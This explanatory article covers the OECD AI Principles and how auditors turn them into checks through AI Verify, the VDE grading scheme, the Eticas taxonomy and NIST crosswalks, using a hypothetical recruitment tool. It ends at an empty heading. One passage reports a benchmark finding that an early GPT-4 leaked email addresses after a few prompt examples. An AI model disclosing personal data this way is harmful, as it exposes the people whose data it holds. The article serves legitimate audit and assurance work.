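# Using the OECD AI Principles to Test AI Systems and Report the Results

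## What the OECD principles ask for and what they leave open

The OECD AI Principles are five short statements about how people should build and use artificial intelligence. They cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights, fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, adopted them in May 2019 and last revised them in May 2024. They form the first section of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The second section makes five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and changes in the labour market. The OECD often uses "AI Principles" for all ten items, but only the five values-based principles in the first section apply directly to a single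 AI system.

Governments and companies often start from the five OECD principles when checking whether an AI system is acceptable. The principles list subjects to examine but give very little guidance on how to examine them or what result would be good enough.

### A commitment without legal force

The OECD AI Principles are a Recommendation, which is not legally binding. OECD members could instead have adopted a Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain. A government that adheres to the Principles makes what the OECD calls "a political commitment", and other adherents expect it to do its best to carry them out. A company that ignores the Principles breaks the law only if a separate law requires the same thing. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post on the 2024 revision, defends this arrangement by arguing that countries with different legal systems can adapt the text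 at their own pace.

The Recommendation's definition of an AI system has nevertheless become part of binding law. In a report to its Council on the Recommendation's first five years, the OECD (2024) noted that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the definition. It describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

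More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities worked on the original text in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019. Agence Europe's news report *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) counted 42 signatory countries, including the United States but not China. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles derived from the Recommendation.

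The OECD has revised the text twice since then. In November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the definition covers software that generates content and that some systems keep changing after deployment. In May 2024 it rewrote parts of the Principles, and generative AI was again a main reason.

Sources differ on the number of adherents. In December 2023 there were 46, made up of the 38 OECD members and eight other countries: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The blog post on the 2024 revision gives 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, and Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) lists it as one of ten non-member adherents, which would bring the total to 48. The OECD's overview page gives 47 but may be out of date.

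### The five principles, clause by clause

A hypothetical recruitment tool illustrates the clauses. An employer buys software that scores each job applicant with a classifier (a model that sorts or scores cases) and summarises each CV for the recruiter with a language model. The OECD distinguishes AI actors, who play an active part in a system's life, from stakeholders, a wider group that also includes everyone the system affects. The vendor is an AI actor, and so is the employer, as the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use, whether or not it built it). An applicant is a stakeholder but not an AI actor, so most of the duties in the text fall on others.

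Unlike the other four principles, clause 1.1, on inclusive growth and well-being, asks all stakeholders to pursue good outcomes for people and the planet, such as greater human capabilities, less inequality and a protected natural environment. The 2024 revision explicitly added environmental sustainability. This principle is the hardest of the five to apply to one product, because most of these outcomes concern whole economies. A tester could reasonably check whether the recruitment tool widens or narrows access to jobs for under-represented groups, but might not get much further.

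Under clause 1.2, AI actors should respect human rights, democratic values and the rule of law from a system's design to its retirement. Its long list of values includes non-discrimination, dignity, privacy, fairness and labour rights. AI actors should also put safeguards in place, such as human oversight. In 2024 the OECD moved privacy into the heading, added misinformation and disinformation, and extended the safeguards to deliberate or accidental misuse and to uses outside a system's intended purpose. The last addition matters for the recruitment tool because a manager might run existing staff through the applicant score to decide whom to dismiss, a use its makers never tested.

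Under clause 1.3, AI actors should provide four kinds of information. They should give people a general understanding of the system, including (since 2024) its capabilities and limitations. They should tell people when they are dealing with AI, including at work. Where feasible and useful, they should explain plainly the data, factors or logic behind an output. They should also give people harmed by an output information that lets them challenge it.

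Under clause 1.4, systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle, including in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. In its report to the Council, the OECD linked this addition to the debate about humans losing control of AI at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. For the recruitment tool, it means only that the employer must be able to switch off the score and continue hiring. The OECD also added a provision on protecting the integrity of information where technically feasible, in response to concerns about synthetic content and public debate, which has little relevance to a recruitment tool.

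In 2019, clause 1.5 was a single sentence that made AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles. The revision moved two duties into it from clause 1.4, because the OECD concluded that they apply to every principle. One is traceability, which means keeping records of datasets, processes and decisions so that someone can later analyse an output or answer an inquiry. The other is risk management in each phase of the system's life, in co-operation with suppliers, users and others where appropriate. The risks now include risks to labour rights and intellectual property, and the OECD narrowed "bias" to "harmful bias". The OECD's explanatory page, *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, adds that organisations should be able to demonstrate proper functioning, which is the closest the Principles come to requiring evidence. Organisations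 could do this, for example, by documenting key decisions or allowing audits "where justified".

| Clause | Who should act | Words that leave the standard open |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Growth and well-being | All stakeholders | "beneficial outcomes" |
| 1.2 Rights, fairness, privacy | AI actors | "appropriate to the context" |
| 1.3 Transparency | AI actors | "meaningful", "where feasible and useful" |
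| 1.4 Robustness and safety | Nobody in particular | "unreasonable", "as appropriate", "as needed" |
| 1.5 Accountability | AI actors | "based on their roles", "their ability to act" |

The row for clause 1.4 has a gap because the clause specifies how systems should be and which mechanisms should exist, but not whether the vendor or the employer must supply them. A general line before the five principles calls on all AI actors to implement them "according to their respective roles", so the two companies have to agree on who does what, preferably in the contract.

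### Why a principle is not yet a test

A test needs something to measure, a value that counts as good enough, evidence that others can inspect, and someone to judge the result. None of the five clauses supplies these. Clause 1.3 is a good example because it is the most detailed on what people should receive.

Suppose an applicant with a low score receives a rejection with an added line saying that the employer used automated tools to assess the application. The applicant now knows about the AI, so the employer has provided one of the four kinds of information. Whether it has given a plain account of the factors behind the score depends on what a tester measures. The tester could check the reading level of the notice, ask a sample of rejected applicants to name the main reason for their score, or count how many manage to lodge a challenge that addresses that reason. A notice can do well on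 the first measure and badly on the others. If 70 percent of the sample name the right reason, the clause doesn't specify whether that is enough. It also doesn't specify whether the employer should keep the text of the notice, a log of who received it or the results of a user study, or whether the employer may assess its own notice.

OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, another explanatory page, narrows the choice a little. Disclosure should be proportionate to the importance of the interaction, and transparency generally does not extend to source code or proprietary datasets. The guidance allows more choice about explanations. An AI actor may give the main factors in a decision, the determinant factors, the data or logic behind the result, or the reason a similar-looking case came out differently. Two employers could therefore give different kinds of explanation and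 both follow the guidance. A list of main factors such as "experience and qualifications" may be accurate for every applicant but too general to help any of them. Explaining why a similar candidate got an interview would be far more useful to an applicant challenging the decision, but it could reveal information about the other candidate.

The qualifiers leave still more open. The phrase "appropriate to the context" occurs in three of the five principles. It is sensible, since a song recommendation does not need the explanation that a lost job does, but the text does not settle whose description of the context counts. The employer, with 20,000 applications a month, may conclude that individual explanations are impossible, while the applicant who lost the job may conclude that they are essential. "Consistent with the state of the art" means that the standard changes over time, so a notice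 that was adequate in 2019 may no longer be. "Where feasible and useful" weakens the demand on more opaque classifiers, because it is easier to argue that explaining them is not feasible.

The OECD had reasons for this looseness. Its explanatory page warns that requiring explanations can reduce accuracy, privacy or security, and can put small companies at a disadvantage. The 2019 wording asked for plain information about factors and logic that people could use to challenge an outcome. The 2024 revision widened the clause to cover everyone an output affects, but loosened it by asking for plain information only where feasible and useful. It also no longer describes what people who want to challenge an output should receive.

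Governments have turned the transparency clause into different kinds of rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3*, a comparison of AI rules across countries, found a "patchwork" of requirements. Some rules concern watermarks on AI output, others duties to disclose, and others a right to request information. Details differ even between jurisdictions that impose the same kind of requirement. In the OECD's 2024 report, adherents that had difficulties said the main one was translating the Principles into practical measures. The OECD also counted 1,020 AI policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions by January 2024. That count is good evidence of government activity, but it doesn't show whether any particular system has become more transparent.

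### Three things that "benchmark" can mean

*Evolving with innovation* calls the Principles both a benchmark and a checklist in the same sentence. A benchmark may be a list of headings, a minimum standard or a scale, and a company's claim to "meet the OECD benchmark" has a different meaning in each case.

The Principles already work well as a list of headings. The vendor of the recruitment tool can sort its evidence under the five titles, and a buyer will notice if there is nothing under robustness. But filling in every heading shows only that the vendor had something to put under each. Longer lists, such as the 11 principles in Singapore's testing framework, have the same use and the same limit.

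A minimum standard needs a threshold that a system must meet to pass. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for teams in the UK public sector, is meant to establish a "minimum baseline" of testing. Teams using it write down target values at the design stage, such as a maximum acceptable error rate. One of its examples is a rule that no group should make up less than 15 percent of the training data. The OECD Principles set no such thresholds, so a vendor that announces a pass "against the OECD Principles" is crediting the OECD with a threshold that someone else chose.

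A scale allows comparison between things or over time. The OECD published one in 2026, the OECD.AI Index, but it scores countries, and its five components follow the recommendations to governments rather than the values-based principles. The OECD warns that the Index is not a country ranking or an absolute measure of implementation, and that year-to-year changes need careful interpretation because the indicators may also change. Comparing two recruitment tools would require the same metric, measured by the same method on similar applicants. Computer scientists also use "benchmark" to mean a fixed set of inputs with a scoring rule. "Benchmark test" is a safer term for this, because a high score on one does not measure how well a system meets the Principles.

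### Testing, evaluation, audit, assurance and certification

"Testing", "evaluation" and "assurance" overlap in everyday use. In one place, the UK framework defines testing as generating evidence, evaluation as interpreting it in context, and assurance as giving confidence in the system. It also reserves "testing" for the whole system and "evaluation" for the model inside it, which does not fit easily with the first distinction. Running 2,000 past applications through the classifier and recording the error rate for men and for women is a test. Deciding whether a gap of four percentage points matters when the score only orders a shortlist is evaluation. A process check involves no measurement and instead uses documents to establish what the organisation did, such as whether anyone reviewed the training data before launch.

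*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against predefined standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. An organisation's own staff carry out an internal audit. They can examine source code and training data and have faults fixed before launch, but outsiders trust their findings less and seldom see them. Third parties carry out an external audit, which is more credible, but if it comes after launch, harm may already have spread. An auditor who has only clause 1.3 to work with has no predefined criteria and must write them first, and two competent auditors may well write different ones.

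Assurance, the broadest of these terms, covers the evidence and independent checks that give other people grounds to rely on a claim about a system. Certification is a body's written statement that a system or organisation meets a particular standard, and a certificate is no more useful than that standard. Accreditation recognises that a certifier or test laboratory is competent, but does not approve any AI system. The EU's AI Act adds conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. In some cases a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, carries out this check. Verma and colleagues list hiring among the high-risk uses.

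The OECD Recommendation does not set up a certificate or a body to issue one. Several adherents told the OECD that they wanted the Principles translated into technical standards and certification processes, which suggests that they saw this as a gap.

### Whether the agreement is real

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that the problem goes deeper than a lack of detailed guidance. Fairness and dignity are "essentially contested concepts", meaning that reasonable people disagree about what they require because they hold different political and philosophical beliefs. People who disagree can all sign a vague principle, and the conflict emerges only when somebody has to apply it. One employer may consider a recruitment tool fair if it shortlists men and women at equal rates, another if its error rates are the same for both. Both can endorse clause 1.2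 in good faith. Mittelstadt therefore argues that agreement on a principle does not carry over to the rules and requirements people derive from it, and that each step in deriving them needs its own justification.

Other work from the same year supports the factual part of this. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, mapped the guidelines that existed at the time and found convergence on five principles (transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy), but substantial divergence over what they mean, why they matter and how to implement them. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for applying such principles, included the OECD's text in its comparison and described the consensus as fragile, because different terms make it hard to be sure that people mean the same thing. *Evolving with innovation* takes the opposite view of the OECD's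 vocabulary, saying that the organisation avoided the word "ethics" as too subjective and preferred specific terms such as "fairness". But fairness is one of Mittelstadt's main examples of a contested concept, so the substitution does not remove the problem.

Mittelstadt also compares AI development with medicine, where shared principles have had real influence, and finds that AI lacks what made them work there: common aims and duties to a client, a long professional history, proven methods of translating principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. A meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites found that the mere existence of a professional code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and that codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. The point about legal accountability is now weaker, at least in Europe,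 where the AI Act imposes binding duties. Translating principles into practice remains a problem even with binding law, because a statute that requires "appropriate" transparency would raise the same disputes.

The best reply is that people who disagree about fairness can still agree to put their evidence about it in the same place. OECD's *From principles to practice* makes this case for the many tools that claim to support trustworthy AI. Information about them is scattered, and a common framework lets users compare them, though it does not assess the quality of any one tool. According to OECD's *Building trust in AI*, the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI and the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit call for similar information in different amounts of detail, and without a common structure readers struggle to compare one company with another. *Closing the AI Accountability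 Gap* (2020), which proposes a method of internal audit, cites Mittelstadt's criticism but still treats principles as a usable guide until more formal standards exist, because auditors can hold an organisation to its declared principles before it launches a system.

The reply only partly succeeds. If one vendor reports equal shortlisting rates under "fairness" and another reports equal error rates, the two figures share a heading but aren't comparable, and a hurried buyer may take them for the same thing. To prevent that, each vendor has to state next to its figure which meaning of fairness it chose and why. That is also the justification Mittelstadt wants for each step, and a common heading at least makes it easy to see when a vendor has left it out.

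## Turning a principle into checks that evidence can answer

The AI Verify Testing Framework is a voluntary checklist from Singapore that breaks 11 AI principles into questions that can be answered with a document or a measurement. Two government bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission, launched it as a pilot on 25 May 2022. It became open source on 7 June 2023. At that stage it covered only models that learn from labelled examples, such as classifiers, and the edition of 29 May 2025 added generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation's online guide, *AI Verify Testing Framework*, gives these dates and lists Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines among the companies that advised on the framework. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that Singapore has since launched a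 separate starter kit for AI agents, which covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes.

### Principle, outcome, process, evidence

The current checklist is a 2025 document by IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*. ("Traditional AI" here means models that classify or predict rather than generate text or images.) Each item has the same structure. The principle is a property, such as human agency and oversight. The outcome is what the organisation should achieve under that principle, such as independent oversight of how it develops and deploys the system. The process is a step towards that outcome, such as keeping the people who review a model separate from those who train or deploy it. The evidence is what would show that the organisation took that step, in this case a log or register. The organisation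 then ticks "yes", "no" or "N/A" and adds an explanation if necessary.

A "yes" means that the organisation completed the step, not that the step went well. Under Process 3.12.1, for example, an organisation that uses another company's model should build its own test set and check the vendor's accuracy claim. The evidence is a record of that assessment. If the vendor promised 95 percent accuracy and the organisation measured 78 percent, it can still truthfully tick "yes".

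The framework also has no pass marks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*, a commentary by a data protection think tank, the Singapore authorities deliberately did not try to define ethical standards or thresholds, and hoped that testers in each industry would settle on workable ones. Until they do, each organisation sets its own. For the safety tests of generative AI, "relevant stakeholders" decide whether a score is acceptable. The examples given are the system's owner, the product manager and the risk team, who all work for the organisation under assessment.

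"N/A" deserves more suspicion than "no" because, without an explanation, it removes the question from consideration, while a "no" shows readers where work is missing. The explanation is optional, so an auditor would do well to insist on one for every "N/A".

### The recruitment tool

The hypothetical recruitment tool needs a fuller description before anyone can run the checklist on it. The vendor trained the classifier on past applications and the hiring decisions that followed, and the classifier scores each new applicant from 0 to 100. Another company owns the language model that summarises the CVs and rents it to the vendor. The recruiter sees the applicants in order of score, with the summary next to each name, and chooses whom to interview. The recruiter can pick someone with a low score, but with 20,000 applications a month, few recruiters will read that far down the list.

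The recruiter is the end user, and the applicant is the person the output affects. In many consumer products one person is both, but here they are two people with partly opposed interests, which greatly affects how the checks work.

The tool contains a traditional AI model and a generative one, so the checks for both kinds apply. Several checks on suppliers also apply, because the employer built neither model and the vendor built only one.

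### Eleven principles and the OECD's five

The AI Verify Foundation describes the framework as consistent with the OECD's, but it lists formal mappings to four other texts and none to the OECD Principles. The closest alternative is an indirect link through the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists a January 2023 mapping between NIST's own framework and the OECD Recommendation, but that mapping predates the 2024 revision. The matches in the table below are therefore an interpretation of the two texts, and some items could reasonably be matched to other clauses. For example, data governance covers privacy (clause 1.2) but also the origin of data, which belongs to traceability (clause 1.5).

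The table also counts the checks in the 2025 PDF. Many apply to both kinds of AI, so the two middle columns overlap.

| AI Verify principle | Nearest OECD clause | All checks | Traditional AI | Generative AI | Online counter | Technical tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Transparency | 1.3 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 Explainability | 1.3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 Reproducibility | 1.5 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
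| 4 Safety | 1.4 | 17 | 11 | 17 | 17 | 1 |
| 5 Security | 1.4 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 6 Robustness | 1.4 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 7 Fairness | 1.2 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 Data governance | 1.2 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 Accountability | 1.5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 0 |
| 10 Human agency and oversight | 1.2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 11 Inclusive growth and well-being | 1.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
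| Total | | 112 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 5 |

The AI Verify Foundation also shows a count of checks on its website, so anyone who quotes a number should name its source. The website's count matches the PDF's generative AI column for seven of the 11 principles, and the Foundation's software for filling in the checklist covers only generative AI, so the count probably reflects an edited version of the generative AI set. It is unclear why the other four principles differ. An employer that assessed the recruitment tool with the software alone would miss eight checks that apply only to traditional AI, including the one that compares the classifier's error rates across groups. It would need the PDF or the spreadsheet for those.

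Clause 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, has 41 of the 112 checks. Clause 1.1 has two, one about the environment and one about people and society, and the description of that principle repeats the OECD's wording almost exactly. This difference is roughly as expected, since engineers have decades of practice in checking security and very little in checking whether a product makes a society more equal. But the number of checks is a poor guide to a principle's importance, or even to how fully it is covered. Clause 1.2 has 26 checks, but none mentions human rights or labour rights by name, although both are in the OECD's text.

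### One clause, down to a document

For example, the part of the transparency clause (1.3) about the factors behind an output maps to the framework's transparency principle, and then to process 1.1.4.

| Level | Content | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| OECD clause 1.3 | Plain information on the data, factors or logic behind an output | People the output affects |
| Outcome 1.1 | Necessary information about the system, "where possible" | End users, subjects and other relevant parties |
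| Process 1.1.4 | The factors behind a decision, and the fact that an automated system made all or part of it | Those using the system or "impacted" by it |
| Evidence for 1.1.4 | Correspondence that communicates the factors | End users |

Process 1.1.4 is better than the clause in one respect, because it covers decisions that a system "materially influenced" as well as those it made. The employer therefore cannot tick "N/A" on the ground that a recruiter makes the final decision. The process is also specific enough for two people to agree on whether someone carried it out.

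The applicant appears at each level down to the process, but the evidence in the last row covers only end users. IMDA and the Foundation give the example of a message from an online shop: "You are being shown this product because you bought this item." Covering only end users does no harm there, because the shopper is both the user and the person affected. It is a problem in recruitment, where the recruiter is the user and the applicant is the person affected. The vendor could show each recruiter a panel listing the main factors behind a score, file a screenshot of it as evidence and tick "yes" without telling applicants anything.

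An auditor should therefore follow the wording of the process and ask the employer for the rejection notice that applicants receive. A template shows only what the employer meant to send, so the auditor also needs a log of sent notices and a sample of, say, 50 of them. The auditor can then compare the factors in the notices with the results of process 2.1.1, a technical test that measures how much each input contributes to the classifier's output. If the notices cite "experience and qualifications" and the test shows that postcode has a large effect on scores, the employer has given applicants reasons, but not the factors behind its decisions. Process 1.1.4 does not require this comparison.

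### Whether any check covers the right to challenge

Clause 1.3 also covers challenges to an output. Five of the 112 checks touch on whether a person can make such a challenge, but none focuses on it.

Process 1.6.1 provides a channel through which end users and outsiders can report adverse impacts, with protection for whistleblowers. An applicant could use it to complain, but the organisation only has to receive the report. Process 7.9.1, on monitoring fairness after launch, has an evidence line about feedback from people the system affects, with redress "if feasible". Process 9.1.1, on the organisation's AI policy, includes "mechanisms for recourse" in a long list. (The evidence line reads "mechanism for resource", presumably a misprint.) Process 9.10.1 mentions time and money for recourse, but is mainly about collecting feedback from organisations and individuals that deploy or operate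 AI.

Process 10.3.1 comes closest. It mainly covers the role of humans in overseeing the system, but its evidence includes a way to escalate any dispute about an AI decision or output, with a suggested log of past disputes and their outcomes. It doesn't specify who may start a dispute, so a procedure only for recruiters who disagree with a score would satisfy it.

An employer could truthfully tick "yes" on all five without ever telling a rejected applicant how to object or reconsidering a single rejection. Anyone who uses the framework to show that a system follows clause 1.3 has to write the missing check. In the framework's format, the outcome might be that rejected applicants can contest a decision that the score influenced. The process would be to tell each of them how to ask for a review, and to assign the review to someone with the authority to change the result. The evidence would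 be the notice, a log of requests with the time each one took, and the number of decisions that changed. A procedure that has reversed no decisions in 5,000 requests is probably not giving applicants a real review.

### What gets measured

Only five of the 112 checks are technical tests, and they fall under four principles. The test of feature contributions (2.1.1) and a comparison of error rates across groups (7.1.1) apply to traditional AI. Two others apply to generative AI and combine benchmark tests with red teaming, one for safety in general (4.1.1) and one for harm to individuals or groups (7.2.1). The fifth, a robustness test (6.1.1), applies to both kinds of AI. For the classifier, the tester measures accuracy on clean data and again after adding noise. For the language model, the tester adds typing errors to the prompts or substitutes synonyms, then checks whether benchmark scores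 drop.

The other seven principles have only process checks. This makes sense for accountability, since no instrument measures whether a company has assigned responsibilities clearly, but less sense for transparency, where a tester could measure whether people understand a notice. Process checks are also not fully distinct from technical tests, because several involve some kind of measurement. Process 3.6.1, for instance, requires running the same input through the model several times and checking that the outputs stay within limits that the system's owner accepts. The organisation files the result as a document, and the framework does not count it as a technical test.

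Most of a completed checklist for the recruitment tool therefore describes what the vendor and the employer did. A reader who wants to know how the tool behaves should start with the five tests and the few process checks backed by measurements. The AI Verify software can generate a summary report from the answers, but a long row of "yes" answers in that report is weak evidence of how the tool behaves.

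### What the generative AI list omits

Five of the 11 fairness checks apply only to traditional AI. They are comparing error rates, testing whether the output would change if, for example, the applicant's gender were different (a counterfactual assessment), choosing fairness metrics, consulting affected communities about what fairness should mean, and defining sensitive features such as religion, gender and race.

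Restricting the choice of metrics is reasonable because the framework's metrics, such as equal false negative rates, compare a model's predictions with correct answers, and a summary of a CV is not a prediction that can be a false negative. This reason does not apply to the other restrictions. A language model can treat people differently by gender or age, as a classifier can, so somebody has to decide which groups to examine. Older applicants may also have views on what counts as a fair summary of a 30-year career, whichever kind of model writes it.

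Suppose the language model tends to leave out explanations for career breaks, and women's CVs contain more of these explanations. Recruiters would then see more unexplained gaps in women's summaries. The main test left for generative AI, process 7.2.1, checks for harmful output, with toxic statements as the leading example. The summaries would pass because they are polite and each sentence is accurate. A counterfactual check, which uses the same CV under a man's and a woman's name, might also miss the problem, because the difference lies in what the CVs contain. Women who have returned to work are the most likely to have thought of the problem, but consulting them is one of the checks dropped from the list.

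The generative AI list is also inconsistent. It keeps process 7.4.1, on tracking how fairness metrics change over the system's life, and process 7.9.1, on watching for violations of their thresholds. Both require metrics to have been chosen, but the list leaves out that step. The simplest remedy is to ignore the label and apply processes 7.5.1, 7.6.1 and 7.7.1 to the language model as well, adapting the metrics to text.

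### Grades instead of ticks

VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, planned ratings from A to G, modelled on the energy labels on household appliances, for properties such as transparency, fairness and robustness (VDE, 2022). It wanted a scale because a yes-or-no answer cannot show that one product does something better than another.

The result is VDE SPEC 90012, by Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*. VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables, a model the AI Ethics Impact Group proposed in 2020. The specification has five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Criteria define when a system fulfils or violates a value. For example, intelligibility is a criterion for transparency. Indicators are questions about a criterion,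 and observables are the possible answers, each with a level from A (best) to G (worst). VDE still lists version 1.0, which refers to the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act instead of the final law.

The German model handles explanations to applicants more carefully than AI Verify does. It has one indicator for explanations to users (T3.3) and another for explanations to affected persons (T3.4). A system gets an A on T3.4 if its explanations draw on feedback from the people affected, for instance through tests with them. It gets a C if the designers tried to inform those people but did not involve them, and a G if the explanations are not adapted to them at all. The model is not much stronger than AI Verify on challenges to decisions. The best level of indicator A2.1 requires a contact point that can enforce reviews of the system's characteristics, but not of one person's rejection. Under A2.2,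 a product still earns a B if only its users can reach that contact point, which in recruitment would exclude every applicant.

The levels are numbered from 0 for A to 6 for G. A criterion's rating is the rounded average of its indicators, and a value's rating is the rounded average of its criteria. Two kinds of indicators can override the average for a criterion: a G on a necessary condition gives the whole criterion a G, and an A on a sufficient condition gives it an A. If a product has several components, the worst one determines the level of each indicator.

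The averaging can hide a serious failure. Intelligibility has four indicators. Suppose the recruitment tool gets an A because the vendor chose the most intelligible models that could do the job, an E for degree of explainability because of the language model, an A for its excellent recruiter interface, and a G because the explanations are not adapted to applicants at all. The scores are 0, 4, 0 and 6. Their average of 2.5 rounds up to 3, so intelligibility gets a D. If the other three transparency criteria each get an A, the average for transparency is 0.75, which rounds to 1. The tool's label then shows a B for transparency even though applicants have no explanation meant for them.

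Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, argue against averaging test results. They work for Eticas, an auditing firm, and their method takes a risk and assigns it a test, a metric, a severity from 0 to 5 and a grade from A to E, with the grade set by the worst result. Their worked example uses published figures from the DecodingTrust benchmark on the leaking of email addresses by an early version of GPT-4. The model disclosed an address it had been given in 0 percent of trials when the prompt contained no example of disclosure, in 51 percent after one example and in 84 percent after three. The severities are 1, 4 and 5, so the grade is E, with a note that the problem is not an isolated one. An average of 45 percent would have hidden the most useful finding, which is that a few examples were enough to make the model disclose addresses it had otherwise withheld.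 The firm publishes its severity thresholds for this risk but not for most others, so a client who gets an E for something else may not be able to check why.

No model removes the need for judgement about what each level should contain. Hauschke and Hildebrandt quote the 2020 report's point that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones, and that each step involves new decisions about values. Mittelstadt makes a similar argument about deriving requirements from principles. Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025), in *Implementing AI ethics*, add a level for principles between values and criteria, because principles guide action while values only describe what is desirable. They tried their version on a robot for finding radiological hazards and on face-swapping software, and they expect that users will have to adapt any such model to each new use. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues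 (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, try to make self-assessment less subjective by treating requirements as a network and scoring them with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links. This may make the scoring more consistent, but somebody still has to choose the requirements and the links between them, and the method does not correct false answers in the self-assessment.

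AI Verify suits an organisation organising its evidence, or an auditor looking for missing work, because each item leads to a document. The VDE model suits a buyer comparing three products. The specification sets no minimum levels, but buyers can set their own and should do so for single indicators, because "at least a C on T3.4" protects applicants in a way that "at least a B for transparency" does not. Grading the worst finding is the best of the three approaches for judging how badly a particular system can fail.

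### Crosswalks

A company that works in several countries may face several of these frameworks. A crosswalk is a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another, so that the company can use the same evidence for both. In May 2025, NIST and IMDA published a crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST's Generative AI Profile, a list of suggested actions for managing the risks of generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation said the crosswalk would make it easier for businesses in the United States and Singapore to meet their AI safety obligations in both countries.

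NIST (2025) lists 212 actions by code and gives one or more AI Verify checks for each. For example, action MS-2.11-002 corresponds to Fairness 7.2.1. The table contains no explanations and does not distinguish strong matches from weak ones. Nineteen of the actions map to a single check, process 9.10.1 on collecting feedback, so one "yes" on Singapore's check might seem to satisfy 19 U.S. actions. Many AI Verify checks have no matching action, so a company that worked only from the table would miss them. These include all 12 reproducibility checks and process 1.1.4, on telling people the factors behind a decision.

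The table also casts doubt on the labels in the fairness section. The framework labels the checks on sensitive features and on consulting communities as only for traditional AI, but the table matches them to actions for generative AI. Whoever made the matches evidently thought those checks were relevant to generative AI. A company that filters the checklist by "generative AI" will miss checks that it would find by following the table.

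Crosswalks go out of date when either framework changes. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) covers ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI against which organisations can seek certification. It uses the numbering of an earlier edition of AI Verify, which had a twelfth heading, "Organisational Considerations", that the 2025 edition does not have. The table matches the standard's controls on impact assessment to Safety 4.1.1. In the 2025 edition, that number belongs to benchmark tests and red teaming for generative AI, which are very different from assessing how a hiring system, for example, affects people's lives. NIST (2023), an earlier table for NIST's general framework, also uses the old numbering.

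Two matched requirements are not necessarily equivalent, even when the match is up to date. The Future of Privacy Forum pairs AI Verify's fairness test with an action that NIST suggests under Measure 2.11. The NIST action is to examine how performance varies across groups, within groups and for intersecting groups, such as older women. The AI Verify test, process 7.1.1, measures the disparity in error rates across groups for a sensitive feature, using metrics that the system's owner selects. The two concern the same subject, and a company could use many of the same measurements for both.

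Suppose the vendor tests the classifier on 400 well-qualified applicants, 100 each of younger men, younger women, older men and older women. The classifier wrongly gives a low score to 20 younger men, 10 younger women, 10 older men and 20 older women. The error rate is 15 percent for men, women, younger applicants and older applicants alike. The vendor can complete process 7.1.1 for gender and again for age and report no disparity either time. If it carries out the NIST action and examines intersecting groups, it will find that older women face twice the error rate of younger women. The AI Verify result therefore does not prove that the vendor carried out the NIST action, although it is sensible to pair the process with the action.

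Labels for the strength of a match would help. Galdon Clavell and colleagues label each of their matches as exact, close, broad, narrow or related. They found no exact match in any of eight other frameworks for their entry on unequal outcomes for protected groups. They call the entry's link to the ISO standard's control on impact assessment close but not exact, because the entry describes a harm and the control describes an activity. An employer can learn from a thorough impact assessment that the recruitment tool disadvantages older applicants, but completing the assessment does not remove that harm.

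## Choosing the risks, the tests and the pass marks

Before testing an AI system, someone has to decide what to test, which harms matter most, what to measure and what result is good enough. AI Verify leaves most of these decisions to the organisation. Two documents from early 2026 give more help. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which reached version 1.0 in January, is a voluntary guide to testing applications built on large language models. The *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which the OECD published in February, covers the harm that businesses do to people and the environment when they build or use AI, and includes a method for deciding which harms to deal with first.

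### What is under test

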